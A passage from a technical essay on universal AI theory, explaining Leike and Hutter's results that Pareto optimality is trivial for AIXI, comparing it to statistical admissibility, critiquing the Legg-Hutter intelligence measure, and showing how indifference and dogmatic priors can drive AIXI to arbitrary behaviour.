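With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, Γ<sub>1</sub> is 1. Suppose the policies first differ at step 3, after rewards of 1 and 0. In μ, the original policy has value 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 3/4 and the rival has value 1/2, which is 1/4 less. If they first differed at step 10, the rival's value would be only 1/512 less. The rival still could not dominate the original, because a dominating policy must do at least as well in every environment.

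μ is computable, and so belongs to the class, even if the original policy is not computable. It depends on that policy only through one finite history and one action, which a program can store in a short table. Leike and Hutter call such environments the policy's buddies. Different rivals may require different buddies, but one for each finite history is enough to cover all rivals.

The construction also works for stochastic policies. At the first history where two such policies differ, the original policy gives some action a higher probability than its rival does, and μ can reward that action. Starting the construction later in a history shows that Hutter's stronger version of the criterion is also trivial.

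No policy dominates any other. Two policies either have the same value in every environment, or each beats the other in some environment. AIXI is Pareto optimal, and so are agents that repeat one action forever or pick every action at random.

An agent built to minimise reward, which Leike and Hutter describe as AIXI's twin sister, is also Pareto optimal. It has the lowest possible value in the universal mixture, and replacing every reward *r* by 1 − *r* would turn it into a maximiser. Suppose that AIXI's first action is left and the minimiser's is right. In an environment that gives reward 1 forever if the first action is right and reward 0 forever otherwise, the minimiser has value 1 and AIXI has value 0. This environment prevents AIXI from dominating the minimiser, however much better AIXI does in all the others. Pareto optimality ignores how likely or how simple an environment is, which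 is why Hutter's balanced version weights the environments.

Hutter's 2002 theorem is still correct, but it does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. In Carnap's terms, Pareto optimality over all computable environments is exact, simple, and useful for stating a universal theorem. It fails his similarity criterion, however, because nobody's informal idea of an optimal agent includes one that tries to minimize its reward.

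### How small a class is enough

Shrinking the class of all computable environments to finite-state POMDPs would not rescue the criterion, because the environment in Leike and Hutter's proof is itself a finite-state POMDP, as they observe. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and the agent receives percepts that need not reveal which state the environment is in. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that a POMDP with infinitely many states can represent any environment. The example with a first difference at step 3 needs only five: the starting state, one for each of the two percepts in the shared history, one for endless reward and one for endless punishment. This example is also deterministic, so restricting the class to deterministic environments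 would not help either.

Excluding endless punishment does not help either. Suppose μ rewards or punishes the agent for only two steps, and the agent's later rewards depend on what it does next. The table shows the worst case for the original policy, where the original policy earns nothing after those two steps and the rival earns all the available reward.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards | Value |
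|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 in total | |
| Original, endless version | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Rival, endless version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Original, two-step version | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11/16 |
| Rival, two-step version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9/16 |

The rival still loses 1/8. Other discounts may require a longer punishment, but a finite one is always enough, because the discounts have a finite sum and so the distant future counts for very little.

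The same holds for sequence prediction, where the environment does not react to the agent and each correct guess earns a reward of 1. Hutter's 2003 introduction presents AIXI's Pareto optimality as the counterpart of a result for this task. If every computable sequence is possible, every predictor is Pareto optimal, even one that always guesses 0. To see why, consider a predictor, a rival, and the first string of bits after which their guesses differ. One possible sequence continues that string with the bits the predictor guesses at the next two steps, and then with zeros forever. On this sequence, the predictor is right at the step where the rival is wrong, does at least as well at the following step, and can fall behind only later. With the same discounts and a first disagreement at step 3, it gains 1/8 at that step and can lose at most 1/16 afterwards, so its total reward is higher than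 the rival's.

For any history and any action, each of these classes contains an environment that is consistent with the history and then rewards that action. Pareto optimality can exclude some agents only if the class rules out some of these ways of continuing a history.

The extreme case is a class with a single environment, where Pareto optimal means optimal. A more interesting case is the class of two-armed bandits. A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the player does not know. The player cannot change the odds, and past results are evidence about future ones.

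A player gets two pulls on a pair of machines and picks the first machine by tossing a coin. A sensible player stays with that machine after a win and switches after a loss. A perverse player does the opposite. If the machines pay 1 with probabilities *p* and *q*, the sensible player's expected reward on the second pull is higher by (*p* − *q*)². For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the sensible player expects 0.675 and the perverse player 0.425. The difference is never negative, and it is zero only when the machines are equally good. The sensible player therefore dominates the perverse one, who is not Pareto optimal.

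Restricting the class excludes one way of learning badly, but the criterion still allows a player who never learns. A player who always pulls the first machine, whatever happens, is Pareto optimal. If the first machine pays half the time and the second never pays, any player who behaves differently has some chance of pulling the second machine, and so expects less.

### Admissibility in statistics

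Statisticians have used a criterion of this kind since Abraham Wald founded statistical decision theory in 1939. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity, called a parameter. Its risk is its expected loss, such as the average squared error, and depends on the parameter's true value. An estimator is admissible if no other has a risk at least as low for every value of the parameter and lower for some value. This is Pareto optimality with estimators in place of policies, parameter values in place of environments, and low risk in place of high value.

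Hutter's theorem also has a counterpart in statistics. *Lecture Notes 11*, from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, states that an estimator with the lowest average risk under a prior is admissible if the prior is positive everywhere and the risk is finite. When the parameter is continuous, each single value usually has probability zero, so an improvement at one point may not affect the average. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) adds the condition that the problem be sufficiently continuous. Hutter doesn't need this condition because his environments form a list and each has positive weight.

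Admissible estimators can be useless. Suppose someone always estimates the mean of a normal distribution as 5, without looking at the data. *Estimation and convexity* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that this estimator is admissible. Its risk is zero if the true mean is 5, so an estimator that dominated it would also have to return 5 with certainty in that case. But any data that can occur when the mean is 5 can also occur when the mean is 6 or 600, so the other estimator would have to return 5 in those cases too, which makes it the same estimator. As in the proof by Leike and Hutter, one favourable case is enough to keep a bad rule from being dominated.

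An exercise in the notes points to a family of distributions for which a constant estimator is not admissible. Let the data be one number drawn uniformly from the interval between θ and θ + 1, where θ is unknown. If the number is 8.2, then θ lies between 7.2 and 8.2, so 7.2 is always closer to θ than 5 is. An estimator that returns 5 when the data allow it, and otherwise returns the nearest value they allow, therefore dominates one that always returns 5. The same admissibility criterion excludes the constant here because the data can rule out some values of θ.

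Even with normal distributions, admissibility excludes something that almost everyone would have accepted. Suppose one wants to estimate *p* unknown means and has a single measurement of each, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. The usual estimate is the list of measurements *X* itself, whose expected total squared error is *p*. Charles Stein had shown that this estimator is inadmissible when *p* is at least 3. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a formula for a better one:

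$$\left(1-\frac{p-2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}\right)X,$$

where ‖*X*‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. With ten measurements whose squares add up to 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, so each estimate moves 40 percent of the way towards zero. If all ten true means are zero, the expected error falls from 10 to 2. The advantage shrinks as the true means move away from zero, but it never disappears.

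For one or two means, the usual estimator is admissible. Wald tried to prove a general result of this kind for one dimension in 1939, but James and Stein did not find his argument convincing, and others later supplied proofs under various conditions. Admissibility rejects the usual estimator in three dimensions but accepts one that answers 5 for every mean. It is a poor guide to which estimators are good, but whether a given estimator is admissible can be hard to determine, and the answer can be surprising. Duanmu and colleagues mention the Graybill-Deal estimator, a well-studied way of combining several normal samples with a common mean, whose admissibility was still an open problem in 2021. Pareto optimality over all computable environments raises no such question, because every agent meets it.

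Admissibility also supports Wald's complete class theorems, which state that, under strong assumptions, every admissible procedure has the lowest average risk for some prior. In the table of four actions, for example, with coin tosses allowed, middle is not the best for any weights and, as the theorems imply, something dominates it. The assumptions matter. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) recounts how Wald had to widen his notion of a Bayesian procedure to cover problems whose parameter spaces are not compact, such as the whole number line.

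Duanmu and colleagues removed the assumptions by allowing infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In their result, a procedure is admissible exactly when it is best for a prior that gives each parameter value a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. This condition rules out some statistical procedures, but it rules out no policy over the class of all computable environments, because every policy there is admissible and therefore best for some such prior. If the agent's lifetime is finite, ordinary weights are enough, as Leike and Hutter showed with their dogmatic priors.

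The comparison shows that the problem comes from combining a weak criterion with an unrestricted class of environments. Pareto optimality requires only that no alternative be better everywhere, so it can rule out an agent only if the class is narrow enough for another agent to beat it throughout. Statistical models narrow the class by tying the data to the parameter. Hutter wanted to assume as little as possible about the world, so he used a class broad enough to make AIXI universal, but with a class that broad every agent meets the criterion.

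### The thirteen-year gap

Hutter presented his theorem at the Conference on Computational Learning Theory in 2002 and repeated the definition and theorem in his 2003 introduction and his 2005 book. The triviality theorem appeared at the same conference series in July 2015. Leike and Hutter do not explain why nobody had published the objection earlier. The tools already existed, since the proof takes about a page and its main device is a choice between heaven and hell, which Hutter had used since 2000.

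A likely reason is that little depended on the criterion. Hutter had always called it a necessary condition, and in both 2002 and 2003 he immediately followed it with the more demanding balanced version. He had also stated the theorem for arbitrary classes of environments, and in some of those the criterion does exclude policies. But this is conjecture, and somebody may have noticed the problem long before anyone wrote it down.

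*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a framework for several agents that learn at once, still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results". A few sentences later, it cites Leike and Hutter on the damage a bad prior can do.

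## Legg-Hutter intelligence and optimality by construction

Hutter's balanced version of Pareto optimality distinguishes between policies because it gives every environment a weight. Averaging a policy's values with these weights gives a single number, by which all policies can be ranked. An agent that minimises its reward ranks last. Legg and Hutter later proposed this average as a measure of intelligence.

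### From a verbal definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. In most of them an individual deals with its surroundings, tries to succeed at something, and has to learn because it does not fully know what it is facing. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

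$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Here *E* is the class of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The value is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. It represents the ability to achieve goals, which are defined by the environment's rewards. The sum over *E* covers the wide range of environments, and the weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses.

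Legg and Hutter limited the total reward so that they would not need a discount rate. They wanted one definition of intelligence, not a family of definitions that vary with a free parameter. But *K* depends on the reference machine, so the formula still has such a parameter. Leike and Hutter make it visible by writing Υ<sub>ξ</sub>. Their version uses discounted values, any universal prior *w*, and the slightly larger class of environments that AIXI considers:

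$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

The measure favours general competence over specialised skill. Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. If the shortest program for the game of chess had 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2<sup>−1000</sup> to the score. They expect a higher score from a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the best record. They rank agents higher still if they remember more of the past or plan further ahead. They illustrate planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at every step. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down at the next step earns sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

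These rankings are plausible, but Legg and Hutter did not calculate any scores. They argue that an agent with a longer memory can adapt to every regularity that the basic learner can exploit, and so does better in general. But no policy dominates another, so there are always environments in which the basic learner does better, and only the weights determine which agent has the higher score.

### One fact stated three ways

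AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. The proof takes one line, because a policy's score is simply its value in the universal mixture:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=V_\xi^\pi.$$

AIXI is by definition a policy with the highest value in ξ, so it also has the highest score.

Balanced Pareto optimality comes to the same thing. Hutter introduced it in 2002 because a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few others, and ordinary Pareto optimality ignores such bargains. A policy π is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every rival π̃,

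$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V_\nu^{\pi}-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\bigr)\ge 0.$$

The left-hand side equals the value of π minus the value of π̃ in the mixture. It is nonnegative for every π̃ exactly when π has the highest value there. "Optimal in the mixture", "balanced Pareto optimal" and "maximally intelligent" therefore describe the same policies, except that Leike and Hutter require an optimal policy to act well after every history, even one containing actions that the policy would never take. Such histories don't affect the score.

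Hutter also bounded how much a rival can gain over AIXI in one environment by doing worse in another. Suppose the rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, by 0.01. Its gain in any other environment is then at most 0.01 times the weight of the environment with the loss divided by the weight of the one with the gain. If the environment with the loss has a complexity of 10 bits and the one with the gain has 13, this ratio is 8 and the gain is at most 0.08. With the complexities swapped, the gain is at most 0.00125. A small loss in a simple environment may thus allow a large gain in a complex one, but not the other way round.

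### The tautology charge

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent is true by construction, because substituting the definitions turns it into "a policy with the highest value in ξ has the highest value in ξ".

AIXI's proponents do not dispute the derivation. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter writes that the measure and his older ordering of policies "in turn define" the agent that is most intelligent by that measure. Leike remarks in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI's top score is no surprise, given how Legg and Hutter defined the measure. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that AIXI has the highest possible score if it and the measure share a reference machine. Legg and Hutter report that they derived the measure's formula from Hutter's ordering of policies, which he had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI.

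*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, also describes AIXI as the agent that maximises the Legg-Hutter score "per definition". It then explains "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights of the universal prior. AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and the report adds that a specialised system may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. This claim is much weaker than the one in the summary of Hutter's 2005 book, that AIXI "behaves optimally in any computable environment", but it is correct and follows directly from the definition.

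But Genewein and colleagues also call AIXI the theoretical limit of superintelligence, which requires the score to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter recognised in 2007 that one must argue that an equation describes intelligence, not just state it. Such an argument is the best reply to the charge of tautology, because if there are good independent reasons for the measure, the trivial theorem identifies the agent that those reasons favour.

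Legg and Hutter offered three such reasons: they derived the measure from experts' definitions, it ranks simple agents sensibly, and it is connected with AIXI, whose optimality is meant to show that high scorers are powerful. The argument from the connection with AIXI is circular if AIXI's optimality is just the top score itself. The ranking of simple agents depends on the weights. Their case therefore rests mostly on the derivation.

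### Testing the case for the measure

The derivation needs five premises:

- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
- Success in very different environments fits on one scale.
- The relevant environments are all the computable ones.
- Simpler environments deserve more weight, in proportion to 2<sup>−*K*</sup>.
- A weighted average is the right way to combine the results.

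Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges the verbal definition by Carnap's four criteria and finds it simple but too broad. Some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, yet hardly anyone calls them intelligent. However, Chen treats the definition as one about adaptation, and the objection applies less to the formula, because surviving frost earns no reward in a game or a puzzle. Chen also complains that adaptation neglects planning, but the formula does reward planning, as when an agent climbs the slide.

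His stronger objection is that nobody can test an agent in every environment, and any selection of environments introduces a bias. Legg and Hutter accept that the score is not computable, but they compare it to Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, which is useful even though finite tests can only look for some of the possible regularities. That is a fair defence of a definition, but comparing real agents still requires choosing a set of tests.

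People who study minds disagree about whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast realists, who regard intelligence as one universal capacity, with pluralists, who see many capacities that cannot be ranked. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and forest animals solve the same abstract problem in different ways, while a pluralist would say that they have different problems. The formula assigns every environment a reward on the same numerical scale and adds up the results, so it presupposes realism and does not help settle the dispute. A common scale is a reasonable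 convention for a machine whose designers choose the rewards, but it is a substantial assumption when comparing species.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems that have to work in ours. One could restrict the class of environments to tasks of current and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), the economists Dominitz and Manski regard intelligence as the general ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities. Someone who considers too few possibilities is certain without good reason, while considering too many means disregarding credible information. By this standard, starting with every computable environment is a poor choice whenever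 the designer already knows something about the world. AIXI can learn such facts later, but until then it has to act on its prior.

Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but they reject weighting those environments by simplicity. Legg and Hutter had defended this weighting by appealing to ordinary intelligence tests. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter infer that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent, and that a measure of intelligence should reward it on average. Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. They point out that simple and complex things coexist, since elementary particles form galaxies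 and organic molecules form mammals.

Part of this objection does not apply to the formula. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has fixed a reference machine, and it measures the length of a rule, not the intricacy of what the rule produces. A short program could in principle generate galaxies. Some preference is also unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight if the total is to be finite. Only finitely many can have a weight above any given amount, so nearly all the very complex ones must have tiny weights. But this does not settle the order of the first thousand or million environments, which matter most. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the remaining ones almost completely determines the score. Genewein and colleagues defend the universal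 prior as mathematically motivated and not arbitrary, but they concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. The objection that nobody has shown shorter programs to be more likely therefore still holds.

Averaging is also a choice. Dominitz and Manski divide decision-making under uncertainty into two steps. The first is to discard dominated actions, which hardly any researcher opposes. The second is to choose among the rest, for which there are several reasonable methods but no single best one. The Legg-Hutter measure belongs to the Bayesian method, which picks the action with the highest average value under some probability distribution. The maximin rule picks the action whose worst result is best. The minimax-regret rule compares each action with the best one in each environment and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

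The three methods can disagree even when there are only two environments and three actions, none of which dominates another:

| Action | Value in A (weight 3/4) | Value in B (weight 1/4) | Average | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Forward | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Left is best by average, middle by maximin, and forward by minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski stress that none of these methods counts as more intelligent than the others in decision theory. The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent therefore assumes the Bayesian method.

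However, the rival methods fail over the class of all computable environments. No policy is dominated, so discarding dominated policies removes nothing. Every policy has value 0 in an environment that never gives a reward, so all policies have the same worst value and maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret ranks all deterministic policies equally, because for each one some environment gives reward 0 forever after the policy's first action and reward 1 forever after any other, which is the largest regret possible. Averaging does distinguish deterministic policies, which is a real argument for it if the class must be this large. But it does so only through the weights, which are the hardest part of the method to justify.

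### Which scores are possible

Leike and Hutter also proved that scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because an environment that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives reward 0 both have positive weight. They showed that no computable policy scores as high as AIXI or as low as the reward-minimising agent.

Computable policies can nevertheless come arbitrarily close to any policy's score. A computable policy can imitate a deterministic one by storing its actions for the first *k* steps in a table and taking a fixed action afterwards. The two policies earn the same expected rewards for *k* steps, so their scores differ by at most Γ<sub>*k*+1</sub>/Γ<sub>1</sub>, the share of the total discount that remains after step *k*. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, ten steps bring the score within 1/1024 of the original. If there are four possible percepts, the table needs 349,525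 entries, one for each sequence of up to nine percepts. The theorem guarantees that a suitable table exists for AIXI but gives no method for filling it in.

An agent with such a table can score almost as high as AIXI and learn nothing after the tenth step. Legg and Hutter would not object to the table itself, since they replied to Ned Block's example of a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers that only performance matters to them. But the table undermines their use of AIXI to support the measure. They cited one of Hutter's theorems about AIXI's long-run performance and inferred that very high-scoring agents in general share AIXI's powerful optimality properties, but an agent that repeats one action after the tenth step need not share them.

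Under some universal priors, no deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999. One such prior gives weight 0.999 to an environment in which the first action α leads to reward 1 forever and the first action β leads to reward 0 forever. It divides the remaining 0.001 among all environments according to another universal prior. A deterministic policy then scores above 0.999 if it starts with α and below 0.001 if it starts with β. An agent that starts with α and then acts foolishly scores higher than one that starts with β and then does everything right, so the score depends almost entirely on the first action.

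Leike and Hutter stated this for all policies, but they had defined policies as deterministic. Leike's thesis makes the restriction explicit and shows that randomised policies fill the gap. An agent that randomly chooses at the start whether to act like AIXI or the reward-minimising agent can have any score between theirs, depending on the odds.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of the Legg-Hutter measure, because any such property would either depend on the specific choices in the definition or be so general that it is weak. Leike and Hutter's two results fit this expectation. Their theorem about computable policies holds for every universal prior, but only because discounting makes the distant future unimportant. The gap appears under a prior constructed to produce it.

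## How the choice of prior can make AIXI do almost anything

The gap in the scores came from a prior that made nearly everything depend on the first action. Leike and Hutter built two further priors that control AIXI's behaviour well beyond the first action. Their indifference prior makes all actions equally good, so AIXI may do anything. Their dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow whatever policy the prior's designer picked. Both priors give every environment a positive weight, so an agent that maximises expected reward under either one fully meets the definition of AIXI.

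### The indifference prior

This construction needs a finite lifetime of *m* steps. Suppose for simplicity that there are two actions, 0 and 1. Take any reference machine *U*, which reads a program *p* and the agent's actions and prints percepts. Now build a second machine, *U′*, that treats the first *m* bits of its program as a mask *s*. At each step *U′* looks at the mask's bit for that step. If the bit is 1, it flips the agent's action, and if the bit is 0, it leaves the action alone. It then runs the rest of the program on *U* with the altered actions:

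$$U'(s\,p,\;a_{1:t}) = U(p,\;a_{1:t}\ \text{xor}\ s_{1:t}).$$

*U′* is still universal. A mask of *m* zeros changes nothing, so any program for *U* also works on *U′* with *m* zeros in front of it.

Feeding coin flips to *U′* produces a universal mixture. The first *m* flips form the mask, so every mask is equally likely. *U* then receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever action the agent takes. The probabilities of the percepts therefore don't depend on the agent's actions, and all policies have the same value.

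In the heaven and hell example, going left was worth 0.75 and going right 0.25. If a fair coin flip first determines whether to swap the two actions, each is worth 1/2 × 0.75 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.5. With a longer lifetime, there is a new coin flip at every step, so working out how the earlier coins fell doesn't help the agent. With a lifetime of 20 steps, the mixture contains about a million scrambled versions of each environment, all with the same weight.

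Under this prior, AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Every policy, including one designed to minimise reward, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence. The proof extends to more than two actions if the machine arranges them in a circle and shifts the agent's choice by a random number of places.

The construction is limited because the mask has to cover the agent's whole lifetime, so every program for *U′* is longer than *m* bits. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer holds. Leike and Hutter point out a similar weakness in Solomonoff prediction, where the error bound guarantees nothing about the first *m* predictions if the shortest program for the sequence has more than *m* bits. But the predictor eventually recovers, whereas the dogmatic prior can prevent AIXI from ever recovering.

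### The dogmatic prior

Pick any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small positive number ε. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves in two ways. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν pays reward 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

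The new prior is universal because every environment keeps at least ε/2 times its old weight. The two coefficients sum to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows, and only their ratio affects what the agent does.

Let ε be 0.01. The coefficients are then 0.5 and 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1 in favour of ν. Suppose AIXI has followed π so far. Both ν and ξ gave the percepts it has received exactly the same probability, so the ratio is still 100 to 1, however long the history. The posterior weight of ν, meaning its share after the evidence, is

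$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{1.01}\approx 0.9901,$$

which leaves 0.0099 for ξ. Let *v* be the value that ξ assigns to continuing with π. Since ν copies ξ while the agent conforms, it assigns the same value.

| Next action | Value under ν (weight 0.9901) | Value under ξ (weight 0.0099) | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one π would take | *v* | *v* | *v* |
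| Any other | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.0099 |

If *v* is above 0.01, conforming is the only optimal action. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because it makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology for fear of hell, their name for reward 0 forever.

Suppose that π always goes left, that going left gives a reward of 0.02 at every step, and that going right would give 1 at every step. AIXI keeps going left as long as its estimate of the value of doing so never drops below 0.01. A single step to the right would show AIXI that ν is false, because ν assigns probability 0 to a reward of 1 after a departure from π, so its weight would immediately fall to zero. The figure of 0.0099 for the value of going right is already calculated on the assumption that, if ν is false, the agent will learn this immediately and earn the maximum reward from then on. AIXI still goes left because 0.0099 is less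 than its estimate for going left.

ν must copy the mixture ξ. Because the two make the same predictions on the left, nothing that happens to an agent there can refute ν. If the extra weight had gone to a cruder environment that gives a reward of 1 for every step to the left and 0 forever after a step to the right, the first reward of 0.02 would refute that environment, and AIXI would go back to acting on ξ.

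The mechanism also works with a finite class of environments and a computable agent. Aslanides (2017) tested it in a small grid world in *AIXIjs*, a thesis that accompanies a browser demonstration of AIXI and related agents. The agent's prior gave a high probability, though less than 1, to the squares next to its starting corner being traps. A trap would take away 5 points per step forever, while waiting in the corner lost the agent only 1 point per step. The grid had no traps, and in the standard set-up of these experiments, one square gave 100 points three times out of four. The agent stayed in its corner for the whole run and never received a positive reward.

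### Imitating any computable policy

If ε is small enough, AIXI follows π exactly for the first *k* steps, where *k* is chosen so that the remaining discounts are negligible. Since there are finitely many actions and percepts, there are finitely many histories of up to *k* steps. After each of them, π has positive value under ξ, because some environment consistent with that history gives further rewards. It is enough for ε to be less than the smallest of these values.

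As with the table that imitates AIXI, copying π for the first ten steps brings AIXI's value within 1/1024 of π's when the discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. So for any computable policy, there is a prior that makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

For every policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which AIXI must follow that policy because no other is as good. The policy doesn't have to be computable, since a finite table can store everything it would do within that lifetime. The indifference prior, by contrast, is a single prior under which all policies are equally good.

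### Intelligence scores from bottom to top

AIXI is guaranteed the highest Legg-Hutter score only if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter proved three results about what happens when the two priors differ.

| Held fixed | Free to choose | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | AIXI's prior | AIXI scores almost as low as any policy can |
| An AIXI | The measure's prior | That AIXI scores close to 0, while other policies score close to 1 |
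| Any computable policy | The measure's prior | That policy scores almost as high as any policy can |

The result in the top row uses a dogmatic prior built for a lookup table that imitates the reward-minimising agent and scores almost as low. The AIXI with this prior maximises expected reward, yet it acts as the minimiser would, because its prior gives every alternative a lower expected reward. Leike and Hutter titled this corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid".

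A prior like the one behind the gap in the scores is enough for the result in the middle row. It gives weight 0.99 to an environment where the reward is 0 forever if the first action is the one the given AIXI takes, and 1 forever if it is any other. Under this prior, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

For the bottom row, Leike and Hutter's example is the policy "do nothing". They derive the result from the dogmatic prior, but a simpler prior also works. It assigns weight 0.99 to an environment that gives reward 1 for as long as the agent does nothing and 0 forever once it does anything else. Doing nothing then scores at least 0.99, and no policy can score more than 1. The simpler prior is enough because a score depends only on the initial weights. It would not keep an AIXI idle in a world with other rewards, since the first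 reward below 1 would rule out the favoured environment.

Balanced Pareto optimality means having the top score, so the same results apply to it. A suitable choice of universal prior can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to balanced Pareto optimality.

### One bit in three

Leike and Hutter give an example from sequence prediction, a task that Solomonoff's theory handles well. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and they consider a policy that gets every third bit right. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than the half expected from guessing by coin toss.

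Suppose the sequence consists only of ones and the policy repeats the guesses 1, 0, 0. With the usual discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the policy's value is 4/7 before a correct guess, 1/7 before the first of two wrong guesses, and 2/7 between them. All these values are far above 0.01. AIXI's estimates approach them as it gains experience, and its early estimates are positive too, so a small enough ε keeps AIXI following the policy forever.

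The agent can learn the correct bit after every guess because, with only two options, a wrong guess reveals the right one, as Hutter noted when he described this task in his 2003 introduction. If AIXI could assume that the bits don't depend on its guesses, it would soon learn that guessing 1 always earns a reward. But its prior also includes environments that react to the guesses, and the one with most of the weight gives no further reward once the agent guesses 1 at the wrong moment. Hutter had already warned that AIXI might not behave like Solomonoff's predictor on this task, because the universal mixture does not treat a wrong guess of 0 and a right guess of 1 as evidence of the same thing.

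### Why prediction escapes

An equally biased prior does little damage to Solomonoff's predictor. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) show that the total probability the predictor gives to wrong bits is at most *k* ln 2 plus a constant if a program of *k* bits computes the sequence. Reducing the weight of the true hypothesis by a factor *c* adds only ln *c* to this bound. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 reduces no environment's weight by more than a factor of 200, and the same bias in a predictor's prior would raise the bound on its total error by ln 200, or about 5.3. An agent with that bias may forever lose almost all the reward it could have had at each step.

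In prediction, the next bit doesn't depend on what the predictor says. A false hypothesis either gives a low probability to some of the bits that arrive, and so loses weight, or predicts them well and does no harm. An agent's hypotheses also concern what would happen if it acted differently. The environment ν correctly predicts everything AIXI experiences, but it can be wrong about what would have happened had AIXI acted differently, and AIXI's decisions depend on those predictions.

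Hutter proved that AIXI learns the value of its own policy, meaning that over time its estimate of what it will earn approaches what it will really earn. Leike and Hutter stress that their results don't contradict this theorem. The agent stuck on the left correctly expects to earn 0.02 per step. It predicts as well as an agent that acts the same way but uses the original mixture ξ, because both mixtures give the same predictions about what follows from conforming. It never learns what going right would bring, because its prior beliefs about going right keep it from trying.

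Passive prediction also has a weakness when only some of the bits matter, such as the labels in a sequence that alternates between complicated images and their labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that, for some computable patterns, the total error on the bits that the pattern fixes is unbounded, even though the error on these bits shrinks towards zero. But the total grows very slowly and the sum of the squared errors stays finite, whereas the loss of a dogmatic AIXI doesn't shrink at all.

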